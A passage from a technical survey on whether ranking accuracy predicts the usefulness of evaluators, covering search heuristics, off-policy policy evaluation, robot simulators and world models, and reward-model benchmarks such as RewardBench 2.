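| City Navigation 4 4 | Fails | 37% | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| City Navigation 3 3 | Fails | 45% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

No cut-off on average error separates the problems where greedy search works from those where it fails. It works on sliding tiles with equal costs despite an error of 33%, but fails on the version with unequal costs, where the error is 29%. No cut-off on Kendall's tau with the true cost separates them either, since greedy search fails on City Navigation 4 4 at 0.62 and works on three-disk TopSpin at 0.42.

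The last column does separate them, at about 0.4. It compares h with the number of steps to the nearest goal, counting every step as 1 whatever it costs. Wilt and Ruml call this the goal distance rank correlation. In domains where all moves cost the same, it equals the correlation with cost. (The paper also prints identical figures for robot navigation, although its moves have unequal costs.)

City Navigation shows how a heuristic can estimate the remaining cost fairly well but give almost no information about the number of remaining steps. The map has 150 cities with 150 places each. All roads in and out of a city meet at one of its places, and the two numbers in a domain's name are the numbers of neighbours each place and each city connects to. The heuristic, h, is the straight-line distance to the goal. Cities are small, so all the places in a city have nearly the same h, whether they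 are next to the exit or far from it. Crossing a city adds little to the path cost but may take many steps, and the number of expansions depends on the steps.

The City Navigation 5 5 map is an exception. Its places and cities have more connections, which makes routes more direct and the straight-line estimate more accurate. The estimate has a Spearman's rho of 0.95 with cost but only 0.07 with steps. Greedy search expanded about as many states as the best weighted A\*, although a rule based on steps would predict failure. Wilt and Ruml explain that a heuristic identical to the true cost leads greedy search straight to a goal, however poorly it correlates with steps, and that this heuristic is close enough to the true cost to benefit. A low correlation with steps is therefore a warning that greedy search may fail, but a very high correlation with cost can override it.

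The figure of 0.4 also rests on few cases. Wilt and Ruml drew the line between 0.42 and 0.38 after seeing the results. A second experiment, with 17 heuristics for the Towers of Hanoi, gives it some support, since greedy search again did very badly below roughly 0.4 and improved as tau rose. The choice between cost and steps mattered less when they compared 462 heuristics for one sliding-tile puzzle with unequal costs, because both correlations helped predict which heuristics would be fast.

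A rank test needs the right reference quantity as well as a rank statistic. In the five-state graph, B comes before C by remaining steps (1 against 2) and by remaining cost (3 against 8), but C comes before B by the cost of the lowest-cost complete route through each state (10 against 11). Remaining steps are the right reference when the goal is a quick answer, and complete-route cost is the right one when the goal is a low-cost route from greedy search.

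Choosing heuristics by their correlation with steps worked well in practice. Wilt and Ruml wrote a program that built a database by repeatedly adding the piece that raised tau the most. For the 11-tile puzzle, it produced the fourth-best of the 462 possible six-tile databases. Greedy search needed 427 expansions with that database, compared with an average of 17,641. With databases from a leading method designed for A\*, greedy search needed 8,530 expansions, but A\* did well under half the work it did with the program's database.

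The program needed no solved puzzles because it searched backwards from the goal and recorded how many steps away each state was. It then computed tau on a random tenth of those states. Ten thousand states were enough for TopSpin, but the sliding tiles needed 1.5 million. All the reference states lie near the goal, so the method can miss errors that occur only far from the goal.

### Training a heuristic to rank

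Most learned heuristics come from regression, which fits a network or formula to known costs by minimising squared error. If greedy search uses only the order, a developer could train for the order instead. Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016), in *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, compared the two approaches on planning problems, where a program must find a sequence of actions such as loading and moving lifts.

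Garrett and colleagues built their heuristics as weighted sums of simple features. The features came from an older heuristic called FF, which finds a rough plan by solving an easier version of each problem and uses the plan's length as its estimate. They counted the actions in the rough plan and the pairs of actions that occur in a particular order. They chose the weights using either ridge regression or RankSVM. Ridge regression minimises squared error with a penalty on large weights. RankSVM compares pairs of states from the same problem and penalises the weights whenever the state farther from the goal does not score at least one unit higher.

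They trained on at most ten problems per domain and tested on others. The table shows results with the pair features. The error is the root-mean-square error in steps, and "solved" is the number of test problems that greedy search solved within 30 minutes.

| Domain | Regression: error | Regression: tau | Regression: solved | Ranking: error | Ranking: tau | Ranking: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
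| Elevators | 3.8 | 0.997 | 15 | 418.8 | 0.9996 | 34 |
| Transport | 27.6 | 0.939 | 4 | 162.1 | 0.980 | 20 |
| Parking | 4.3 | 0.976 | 2 | 18.3 | 0.992 | 8 |
| No-mystery | 1.6 | 0.990 | 2 | 39.4 | 0.997 | 2 |

In the elevators domain, the heuristic trained with RankSVM had 110 times the error of the other heuristic but solved more than twice as many of the 35 problems. Its error is so large because RankSVM doesn't require its scores to be measured in steps.

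Tau does not fully explain these results either. In elevators, a simpler ranking-trained heuristic that used only counts of single actions solved 34 problems, while the regression heuristic in the table solved 15 despite a slightly higher tau (0.9971 against 0.9967). In no-mystery, the original FF heuristic had a tau of 0.984 and solved four problems, more than either learned heuristic in the table.

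Garrett and colleagues attribute the no-mystery result to dead ends, states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. They suspect that failing to recognise a dead end does more harm than misordering two nearby states. Their tau measurements could not have revealed this failure, because they computed tau on the states along one good plan for each problem, and a state on a successful plan is never a dead end. A heuristic could order all those states perfectly and still send the search into dead ends.

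### The perfect-ranking condition

Chrestien and colleagues asked exactly which comparisons a heuristic has to get right. They treat both searches as cases of one rule, which expands the state with the lowest

f = αg + βh

A\* sets both α and β to 1, while greedy search sets α to 0 and β to 1. Suppose a search has expanded only states on some optimal route. Its open list then contains exactly one state that continues the route, along with others that lead away from it. A heuristic is a perfect ranking if, for some optimal route, the state on the route has a strictly lower f than every other state on the list at every step.

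They proved that a search expands only the states on the optimal route it returns if and only if its heuristic is a perfect ranking. This follows because the search always expands the state with the lowest f, so it stays on the route exactly when the next state on the route has the lowest f at every step.

The condition leaves most of the order unconstrained. In the five-state graph, B is the only state off the cheapest route, so greedy search needs only a heuristic that scores B above C, D and E. For example, scores of 9 for B, 3 for C, 2 for D and 0 for E meet the condition. Their tau with the true remaining cost is only 0.33, but they lead greedy search to the cheapest route, which costs 10. The exact heuristic has a tau of 1 and leads it to the route that costs 11.

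An exact heuristic can also be a poor guide for A\* when many routes tie. Chrestien and colleagues describe a five-by-five grid on which an agent moves from one corner to the opposite one and may move only down or left. All 70 routes have length 8, so with an exact heuristic, g + h is 8 at every state and doesn't help A\* choose between states. A perfect ranking scores the states on one of the routes below the rest.

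The training method follows from the condition. For each state i on a known cheapest route, and each state j that would be on the open list at the same time, compute

r = α(gᵢ − gⱼ) + β(hᵢ − hⱼ)

A positive r means that the search would wrongly choose j. The number of positive values is the number of errors, but it is hard to minimise by small adjustments to a network's weights, so the method minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(r)) instead. Each term is close to zero when the pair is in the right order by a wide margin, and grows steadily as the order gets worse. The method does not need the true cost from a state off the route, which would require solving the problem again from that state.

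They tested it in eight domains: Sokoban, mazes with teleports, sliding tiles, Blocksworld, Ferry, N-Puzzle, Spanner and Elevators. Within each domain, the networks had the same design and only the training loss changed. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in some of the harder cases. The middle column for each search is a useful control because it uses a ranking loss but only on states on the route, the same states the squared-error loss uses.

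| Problems | A\*: squared error | A\*: ranking, route only | A\*: ranking, all | Greedy: squared error | Greedy: ranking, route only | Greedy: ranking, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | 36 | 75 | 91 | 76 | 79 | 85 |
| Sokoban, 7 boxes | 42 | 47 | 55 | 43 | 48 | 49 |
| Maze, 60 × 60 | 32 | 35 | 49 | 34 | 36 | 48 |
| Sliding tiles, 7 × 7 | 32 | 36 | 39 | 32 | 35 | 36 |

Most of the improvement came from the additional states in the mazes and from the change of loss in Elevators with A\*. Garrett and colleagues, however, had found that including additional states, the neighbours of the plan, in training made their heuristics slightly worse. The two studies used very different models, so the value of these states probably depends on whether the model is flexible enough to fit them.

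Chrestien and colleagues conclude that ranking is always better than squared error. Their results support this for A\*, where the full ranking loss won in every row of their main table. For greedy search, the matching ranking loss tied with squared error in Blocksworld, Ferry, N-Puzzle and Spanner. The learned heuristics could overestimate, so A\* was not guaranteed to find optimal routes, and the A\* comparison measures only how often the search found a route in the time allowed.

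### When regression did better

Hao, Trevizan and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding GBFS through Learned Pairwise Rankings*, repeated the comparison on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 900 test problems. They trained two existing network designs, GOOSE and STRIPS-HGN, with three targets, and used the trained networks to guide greedy search.

| Training target | GOOSE: problems solved | STRIPS-HGN: problems solved |
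|---|---|---|
| True cost (regression) | 345 | 233 |
| Perfect ranking, as in Chrestien and colleagues | 389 | 111 |
| Hao and colleagues' ranking | 421 | 307 |

With STRIPS-HGN, the perfect-ranking loss solved fewer than half as many problems as plain regression. Part of the gap comes from Blocksworld and Ferry, where training with the ranking loss did not converge and regression solved 50 problems. Without these two domains, regression still solved 183 problems and the ranking loss 111. Hao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the number of training pairs combined with a slow network. They also used the original version of STRIPS-HGN, while Chrestien and colleagues had used an improved one.

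The perfect-ranking loss compares each state on the route with everything on the open list, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the route's length. Hao and colleagues compare each state only with the previous state and that state's other neighbours. The remaining comparisons follow by transitivity. If D ranks ahead of C and C ahead of B, then D ranks ahead of B. For a route of 100 steps with 10 neighbours at each state, this reduces the number of pairs from 45,450 to 1,000.

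Greedy search used only the order of the scores in all of these runs. The failure of one ranking loss therefore shows that training on costs can produce a better order than training on the order itself, if the ranking loss is hard to optimise, not that the search needed accurate costs. A developer who wants a good order still has reason to try regression and to judge the result by its order.

More careful regression can also work well. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* trains networks on true costs and a lower bound from an existing heuristic. In its recommended set-up, the network learns both a correction to the FF heuristic and how uncertain each prediction is. With a limit of 10,000 evaluated states per problem, greedy search using this network solved 88% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 13% using FF alone, and 98% of Ferry problems, compared with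 82%.

In one case from the same experiments, lower error came with worse search. A basic network for Blocksworld had a mean squared error of 2.97 and solved 79% of problems. Raising every prediction that fell below the known lower bound cut the error to 2.74, but the share solved fell to 50%. The correction can only bring a prediction closer to the truth, but it raises the predictions for only some states, which can change their order. The results varied widely between training runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In Ferry, where the error was much larger, the correction cut it from 119 to 10.5 and raised the share solved from 1% to 57%.

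FF, a heuristic that needs no training, solved 430 problems, more than any of the learned heuristics that Hao and colleagues tested. Their best one generally expanded fewer states than FF and found better plans, but its network took longer to score each state, which a test of ranking alone would not have measured.

Developers still use regression, as Chervov and colleagues did for their cube networks in 2025.

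### Where the size of the score still matters

A\* ranks states by g + h, so a heuristic that orders states well by h alone can still perform poorly in A\*. In experiments by Chrestien and colleagues, A\* solved 37% of 60 × 60 mazes with networks trained for greedy search and 49% with networks trained for A\*.

Neither squared error nor a ranking loss prevents the overestimates that void A\*'s guarantee of finding a cheapest route. Sahay's correction, which subtracts the largest overestimate from every score, could also be applied to a ranking-trained heuristic. But if some scores are hundreds of steps too high, subtracting that much leaves most scores far below the true cost, and A\* must expand many more states to rule out a cheaper route.

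Ranking losses also don't guarantee goal-awareness, the property that every goal state scores zero. A heuristic trained by ranking may give a goal any score, and the scores in Hao and colleagues' work can be negative. Scores need not be comparable between problems either, since Garrett and colleagues used RankSVM to compare only states from the same problem. A delivery robot could use such a heuristic to find a route, but not to decide whether its battery will last the trip.

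## How are evaluators of whole policies tested?

A computer can check a puzzle heuristic against exact distances to the goal, but finding a policy's true value requires running it many times, which is often too slow or dangerous. Policy evaluators therefore use old records or a simulator.

### Learning from another policy's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from logs of another policy's decisions. For example, a hospital's records show how patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose, but not what would have happened if a new policy had given a patient another drug. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared several off-policy evaluation methods on policies for treating sepsis.

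One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the logged episodes that the new policy would be more likely to produce. For each decision, it divides the new policy's probability of taking the logged action by the old policy's. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3 at every step, each ratio is 3, and an episode of ten decisions has a weight of 59,049. A few episodes can then determine the whole estimate. If the new policy would never take one of the logged actions, the episode's weight is zero.

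Another approach trains a model of the environment on the logs and runs the new policy inside it. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), the method that predicts the reward from each situation onward, does without such a model. For each logged step, it trains a network Q towards the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward at that step, s′ is the next situation, π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The network supplies part of its own training target. If the logs contain few actions like π(s′), nothing in the data corrects a wrong value for them, and the error spreads back to earlier situations. Targets that are always too high by e lead to an estimate that is too high by e/(1 − γ), which is 200e when γ is 0.995.

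All three methods therefore tend to get worse as the new policy moves away from the logged behavior. Paine and colleagues could observe this because their three training algorithms differ in how far they let a policy stray. Behavior cloning imitates the logged actions, and critic regularized regression does the same but favors those with high estimated values. D4PG is free to pick whatever actions its value network scores highest. The value estimates from training were too high for all three algorithms, by the least for behavior cloning and by the most for D4PG.

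Re-estimating the values with FQE reduced the overestimates. For the two imitating algorithms, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. It remained low for D4PG on the locomotion tasks, in which a simulated humanoid has to run along a corridor or jump over gaps. It was also low on those tasks when Paine and colleagues ranked the policies from all three algorithms together. The overestimates are a differential bias, since their size depends on the algorithm. FQE would have passed an acceptance test that used only imitating policies, and the test would not have detected the low correlation for D4PG.

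### Where the three metrics disagree

DOPE, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, tested whether lower error also leads to better policy choices. Earlier tests of many estimators had measured only error. DOPE scored each estimator separately on absolute error, rank correlation and regret@k, the loss from running only the k policies with the highest estimates.

On the humanoid run task, several estimators had similar errors but ranked the policies very differently. In the table, regret is a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

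| Estimator | Absolute error | Spearman's rho | Regret@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, autoregressive | 21.0 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Importance sampling | 27.9 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Learned model, feed-forward | 30.1 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| DICE | 31.4 | −0.10 | 0.84 |
| FQE, distributional | 32.4 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| FQE, squared loss | 56.3 | −0.02 | 0.99 |

DICE learns a weight for each logged situation and action instead of multiplying ratios over an episode. Its error is only about an eighth larger than importance sampling's, but it orders the policies no better than chance. Distributional FQE, which predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single average, has a larger error than both and a lower rho than importance sampling, but its shortlist of five has the smallest loss. Importance sampling did unusually well on this task; its median rho over the nine tasks in this half of the benchmark was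 −0.17.

In a task where a robot hand inserts a ball, the autoregressive model had an error of 17.1 and a rho of −0.33, while FQE with squared loss had an error of 36.3 but a rho of 0.70. Fu and colleagues noticed that when the autoregressive model ranks policies badly, it gives them all similar values. Similar values can keep the error low without separating good policies from bad ones, as with the evaluator that gave all five plans a score of 0.54. Distributional FQE instead fails by severely overestimating poor policies.

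The other half of the benchmark is harder because its logs come from sources such as random exploration and human operators, and the logged behavior often differs from that of the candidate policies. Ranking the methods by their median result over these tasks gives a different order for each metric.

| Estimator | Median absolute error | Median rho | Median regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQE, squared loss | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
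| Doubly robust | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DICE | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| Variational power method | 586 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Importance sampling | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The doubly robust method combines importance sampling with FQE, and the variational power method is another way to learn weights. By median, importance sampling has the largest error but the lowest regret. The regret result is fragile because regrets vary widely from task to task, and by average FQE does best on both regret and error. Importance sampling and the doubly robust method beat FQE on rank correlation by both median and average. None of these methods ranks policies well, and Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 under the favorable conditions and 0.25 under the harder ones.

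The choice of log alone can decide whether an estimator is useful. With importance sampling on the same candidate policies for the HalfCheetah task, regret@1 was 0.05 when the logs came from a mediocre policy and 0.73 when they came from both a mediocre policy and an expert.

Tang and Wiens suggest shortlisting policies with an estimator that needs little computation, then choosing among them with a better one that needs more. FQE gave the best rankings in their sepsis experiments but needs a new network for each policy, while importance sampling adds little computation per policy. The first estimator only has to keep a good policy on the shortlist, so regret@k is a better measure of its performance than error.

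Researchers still use DOPE's policies. In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a world model on more than a million recorded episodes from 80 environments, and they claim the best results so far on tasks of this kind. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) proposes a way to choose between estimators and evaluates it by the error in the chosen estimator's values. DOPE's results suggest that an estimator chosen this way may not also be the best at ranking policies.

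### Simulators and the size of a mistake

For robots, a common alternative to logs is to run the policy in a simulator. A physics simulator calculates how objects move from their shapes, masses and friction. A world model is a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each action. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses each action based on the latest predicted images, and the world model then predicts the next ones.

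*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a collection of physics simulations of two widely used robot set-ups. The simulations are meant to rank policies in the same order as tests on the real robots, but not to reproduce real success rates.

To test this, they proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). With yᵢ for the real success rate of policy i, and n policies,

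- violation(i, j) = |yᵢ − yⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise
- MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) averages each policy's worst misordering, measured by the gap between the two policies' real success rates. Suppose four policies succeed in 20%, 50%, 55% and 90% of real trials. A simulator that swaps the middle two has an MMRV of (0.05 + 0.05)/4 = 0.025. One that swaps the lowest two has an MMRV of (0.30 + 0.30)/4 = 0.15. Spearman's rho is 0.8 in both cases, although the first swap might only reflect noise in the real trials.

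An MMRV is hard to interpret without the spread of the real success rates. Evaluator B put the five plans in exactly the wrong order, so its MMRV of 0.064 is the worst possible for those plans. The value looks good only because their real success rates lie within 0.08 of each other.

SIMPLER's MMRV averaged 0.056 across three groups of tasks for six policies, which ranged from barely trained to fully trained. Li and colleagues compared this with a common shortcut, measuring how far a policy's actions differ from those in held-out human demonstrations. Ranking the policies by that error gave an MMRV of 0.375. *AutoEval* (2025), which automates trials on real robots, even found a negative correlation between this kind of error and real performance.

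Li and colleagues also varied how closely the simulator's appearance matched the real scene, using three policies that open and close drawers. Across five versions, the average gap between real and simulated success rates ranged from 20 to 33 percentage points, but MMRV was 0.087 in all of them. Adding a photograph of the real background and realistic drawers, but leaving the robot arm unchanged, gave a gap of 25 points and a worse MMRV of 0.142. Matching everything, including the arm, gave the smallest gap, 14 points, and the best MMRV, 0.050.

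Appearance matters because some policies depend on it more than others. Octo-Base, for example, never picked up a can with the simulator's original robot arm but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the recolored arms. *AutoEval* later found that the policy Open-π0 did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but very well on the real robot. It concludes that SIMPLER's reliability depends on the policy being tested.

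### Good order at the wrong level

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind turned the video generator Veo 2 into a world model by training it further on robot recordings. Given the first image of a scene and a sequence of robot movements, the model generates video of what happens next, as seen by four cameras. The team ran eight versions of a robot policy in the model on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and human raters marked each eight-second video as a success or failure. The team also ran the same combinations on real robots.

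The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose roughly in a straight line with the real ones, but were lower. The same was true when the team changed the scenes. For their strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that new distracting objects would lower the success rate the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Over these changes, the Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. Comparing policies on unfamiliar objects was harder because they all did badly, so their real success rates differed little.

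*SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, gives a more extreme case. The cells show real and simulated success rates, in percent, for three policies on two tasks.

| Task | π0: real, simulated | π0.5: real, simulated | GR00T N1.6: real, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 100, 34 | 100, 64 | 40, 0 |
| Store marker | 48, 4 | 60, 20 | 32, 0 |

The simulated rates are too low by an average of 47 points on the first task and 39 on the second, yet MMRV is zero on both. A developer using the simulated rates to choose a policy would choose well, but a rule that required 50% success in simulation would reject a policy that never failed at stacking dishes on the real robot. The simulated rates also differ by 30 points between two equally good policies, an error MMRV does not count because the real gap between them is zero.

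Several newer projects deliberately prioritize ranking. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) names ranking correlation as a key measure of whether a world model agrees with the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to ranking policies and identifying which disturbances cause failures than to matching success rates. *ViTacWorld* (2026), a world model that also predicts touch, reached a Spearman's rho of 0.79 over 12 combinations of task and policy version. It underestimated success rates by 9 points on average, and one of its estimates was off by 26 points. The paper claims only that the model supports relative comparisons between the versions tested.

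There is also no standard correction for the level, because the bias can go in either direction. The Veo model, *SimFoundry* and *ViTacWorld* gave scores that were too low. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy, though one ranked the policies more accurately than the other. The real scores in that comparison came from only five trials per policy and task.

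### When the bias depends on the policy

Several of the 2026 tests found bias that differed between policies. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which pairs simulated and real trials of a low-cost robot arm, found that every policy scored 9 to 31 points higher in simulation. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter and easier to push away.

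The paper concludes that simulated rates are an upper bound on real performance and that comparisons between policies transfer. Even if comparisons transfer for the policies it tested, they may not for others. Because the simulator's errors range over 22 points, it is certain to order two policies correctly only if their real rates differ by more than 22 points.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) shows such a reversal. Its simulator ranked the better of two policies higher in eight of nine comparisons, despite a mean absolute error of 31.4 points. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, and the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. The first estimate was 2.5 points too low and the second was almost 39 points too high, so the simulator ranked the worse policy higher. Choosing that policy would lower the real success rate by only 5 points, but an error as large as the second one could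 reverse a much larger difference.

An evaluator's errors can also be largest for the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested two world models on eight policies, using a physics simulator as the reference. Its own model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average. The comparison model had a rho of 0.90, but it underestimated the three best policies, with true rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Its estimates were therefore 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which put the best policy last of the three. Anyone using this model to choose which version to keep would have missed the best one.

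World models often overrate weak policies by generating false successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that show a task as completed after the gripper has missed the object. Its own model reduced the mean absolute error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, with a rho of 0.937 against a physics simulator. Its average bias was 0.4 points because most of the remaining errors cancelled out.

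Training on recordings of failures seems to make estimated success rates more accurate. Based on lines fitted to its estimates, *ProWorld* (2026) would score a policy with a real success rate of 10% at about 26% without these recordings and about 19% with them. Its ranking of policies was already good and improved less, with rho rising from 0.91 to 0.94.

### What a good result covers

A simulator's high correlation applies only to the policies and tasks on which it was measured. For example, *BWM* (2026) compared success rates in the world model Ctrl-World with those in a physics simulator, over five versions of one policy, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.99. *ProWorld* compared Ctrl-World with real robots, over 12 combinations of policy and task, and found a correlation of 0.33. *BWM* treats its own model's 0.98 on the first test as evidence of reliable ranking, but Pearson's r does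 not measure order directly, and any correlation over five policies is very uncertain.

*DexTouch-WM* (2026) illustrates the difference between Pearson correlation (r) and rank order. On two of its tasks, two world models both had an MMRV of zero, but the one with better average results overall had a slightly lower r.

The evaluator's input also affects what a test measures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a world model to estimate the success rates of six policies over 90 sessions each, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. The estimates closely matched real performance, with an r of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. But the model was given the policy's sequence of actions for each session, so the policy never reacted to the generated images. The test therefore shows whether the model predicts the consequences of known actions, but not whether small errors in its images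 would change the policy's actions, as they can in a closed loop.

### Looking for unsafe behavior

The Gemini Robotics Team also used their world model to test safety in situations that would be risky to stage. They generated scenes containing a safety risk, such as a knife or a person's hand, together with an instruction that left room for a mistake. A language model filtered out scenes whose risk was clear from the picture or the instruction alone. The team then ran their strongest policy in the remaining scenes and looked for unsafe behavior.

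The simulated robot touched a human hand next to a red block when told to grab the block quickly. It also closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behavior from the real robot.

Such a search doesn't need an accurate success rate or a correct ranking, because a trial with props can confirm each hazard it finds. But it cannot show how many hazards it missed. The team compared the model's predictions with real robots only on success at ordinary tasks, not on rates of unsafe behavior, and the model still has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. A policy that looks safe in these eight-second videos could still be unsafe on a real robot.

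## Does ranking accuracy predict how well a reward model works?

Developers can measure a robot policy's true success rate by running enough trials, but most answers from a language model have no comparable number. Developers can instead ask people which of two answers is better. Reward models are usually trained on these choices and tested by how many such choices they predict correctly.

### Learning scores from comparisons

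For the reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. With r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers the first is

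P = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

which is close to zero when the chosen answer is far ahead and grows steadily as it falls behind.

These formulas use only the difference between two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant added to the scores can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted choice. The comparisons therefore give the scores no fixed zero. A score of 2 could belong to the best answer to one prompt and the worst answer to another, so the training data provide no basis for accepting every answer that scores above 2.

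Developers can set a reward model's zero point by convention. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the original language model's answers averaged zero. This makes reward models easier to compare, but a score of zero still doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that people's choices are consistent with one another. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match their choices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for choices to fit the model, and warns that they can fit perfectly even when people habitually favour concise answers or familiar formats. The learned scores will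 then rank the worse answer higher whenever the habit outweighs the difference in quality. A test set labelled by people with the same habit would count those rankings as correct.

### Early evidence on accuracy

The most direct test of a reward model is to train a language model with it and judge the result. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this expensive and noisy, since the outcome also depends on the training algorithm and its settings. Pairwise accuracy on a fixed benchmark doesn't require this training, so it became the standard measure.

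In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether ranking accuracy predicts how well a reward model works. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect stand-ins. For each of the 90 pairings, they measured how much true reward a language model gained by optimizing the stand-in, as a fraction of what it gained by optimizing the true reward.

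Spearman's rho between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Their ten reward models differed only in label noise, so the relationship might be even weaker among reward models with different architectures or training data.

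The quality of the answers being compared also mattered. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the test set paired middling answers with poor ones, and best predicted PPO results when it paired top answers with middling ones, probably because PPO pushes a language model further towards top answers. Expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed rates, was nearly useless as a predictor, with a rho of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

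### A benchmark that predicts selection but not training

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct answer highest, so random guessing gets 25%. This is harder than ordering pairs. A reward model that misorders the correct answer and a wrong one 10% of the time can fail on 10% to 30% of the prompts, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same prompts.

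The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones, so the domain tests the size of reward differences as well as their order.

To test whether the benchmark predicts best-of-N results, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 answers from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven sets of tasks. Benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-N results. When stronger language models supplied the 16 answers, too many were correct for the choice of reward model to make much difference. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies when the candidate answers differ in quality.

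The team then used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, and the table shows six of them. The language model averaged 54.1 on the PPO test tasks before training. The best-of-16 figures come from a different mix of tasks.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
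| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and gave the top best-of-16 results, but PPO training with it barely improved the language model. The best PPO result came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower on the benchmark.

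Across all 17 reward models, Spearman's rho is 0.79 between benchmark score and best-of-16 result, and −0.04 between benchmark score and PPO result. Pearson's r for the PPO results is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the reward model in the last row. The benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but it is almost no help in predicting which of the decent ones will train a language model best.

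The team attributes the poor PPO results of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models to lineage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both started from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers trained them further. All three reward models built from the Llama version scored above 69 on the benchmark, but none raised the language model's score above 56.4. Reward models trained only on Skywork data also did worse, which the team attributes to a mismatch between that data and the prompts used in PPO. The team advises applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

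The lineage finding comes from three reward models and one language model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The same 17 reward models also showed a similarly weak link to PPO on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and another benchmark called PPE.

### Why training depends on the size of the differences

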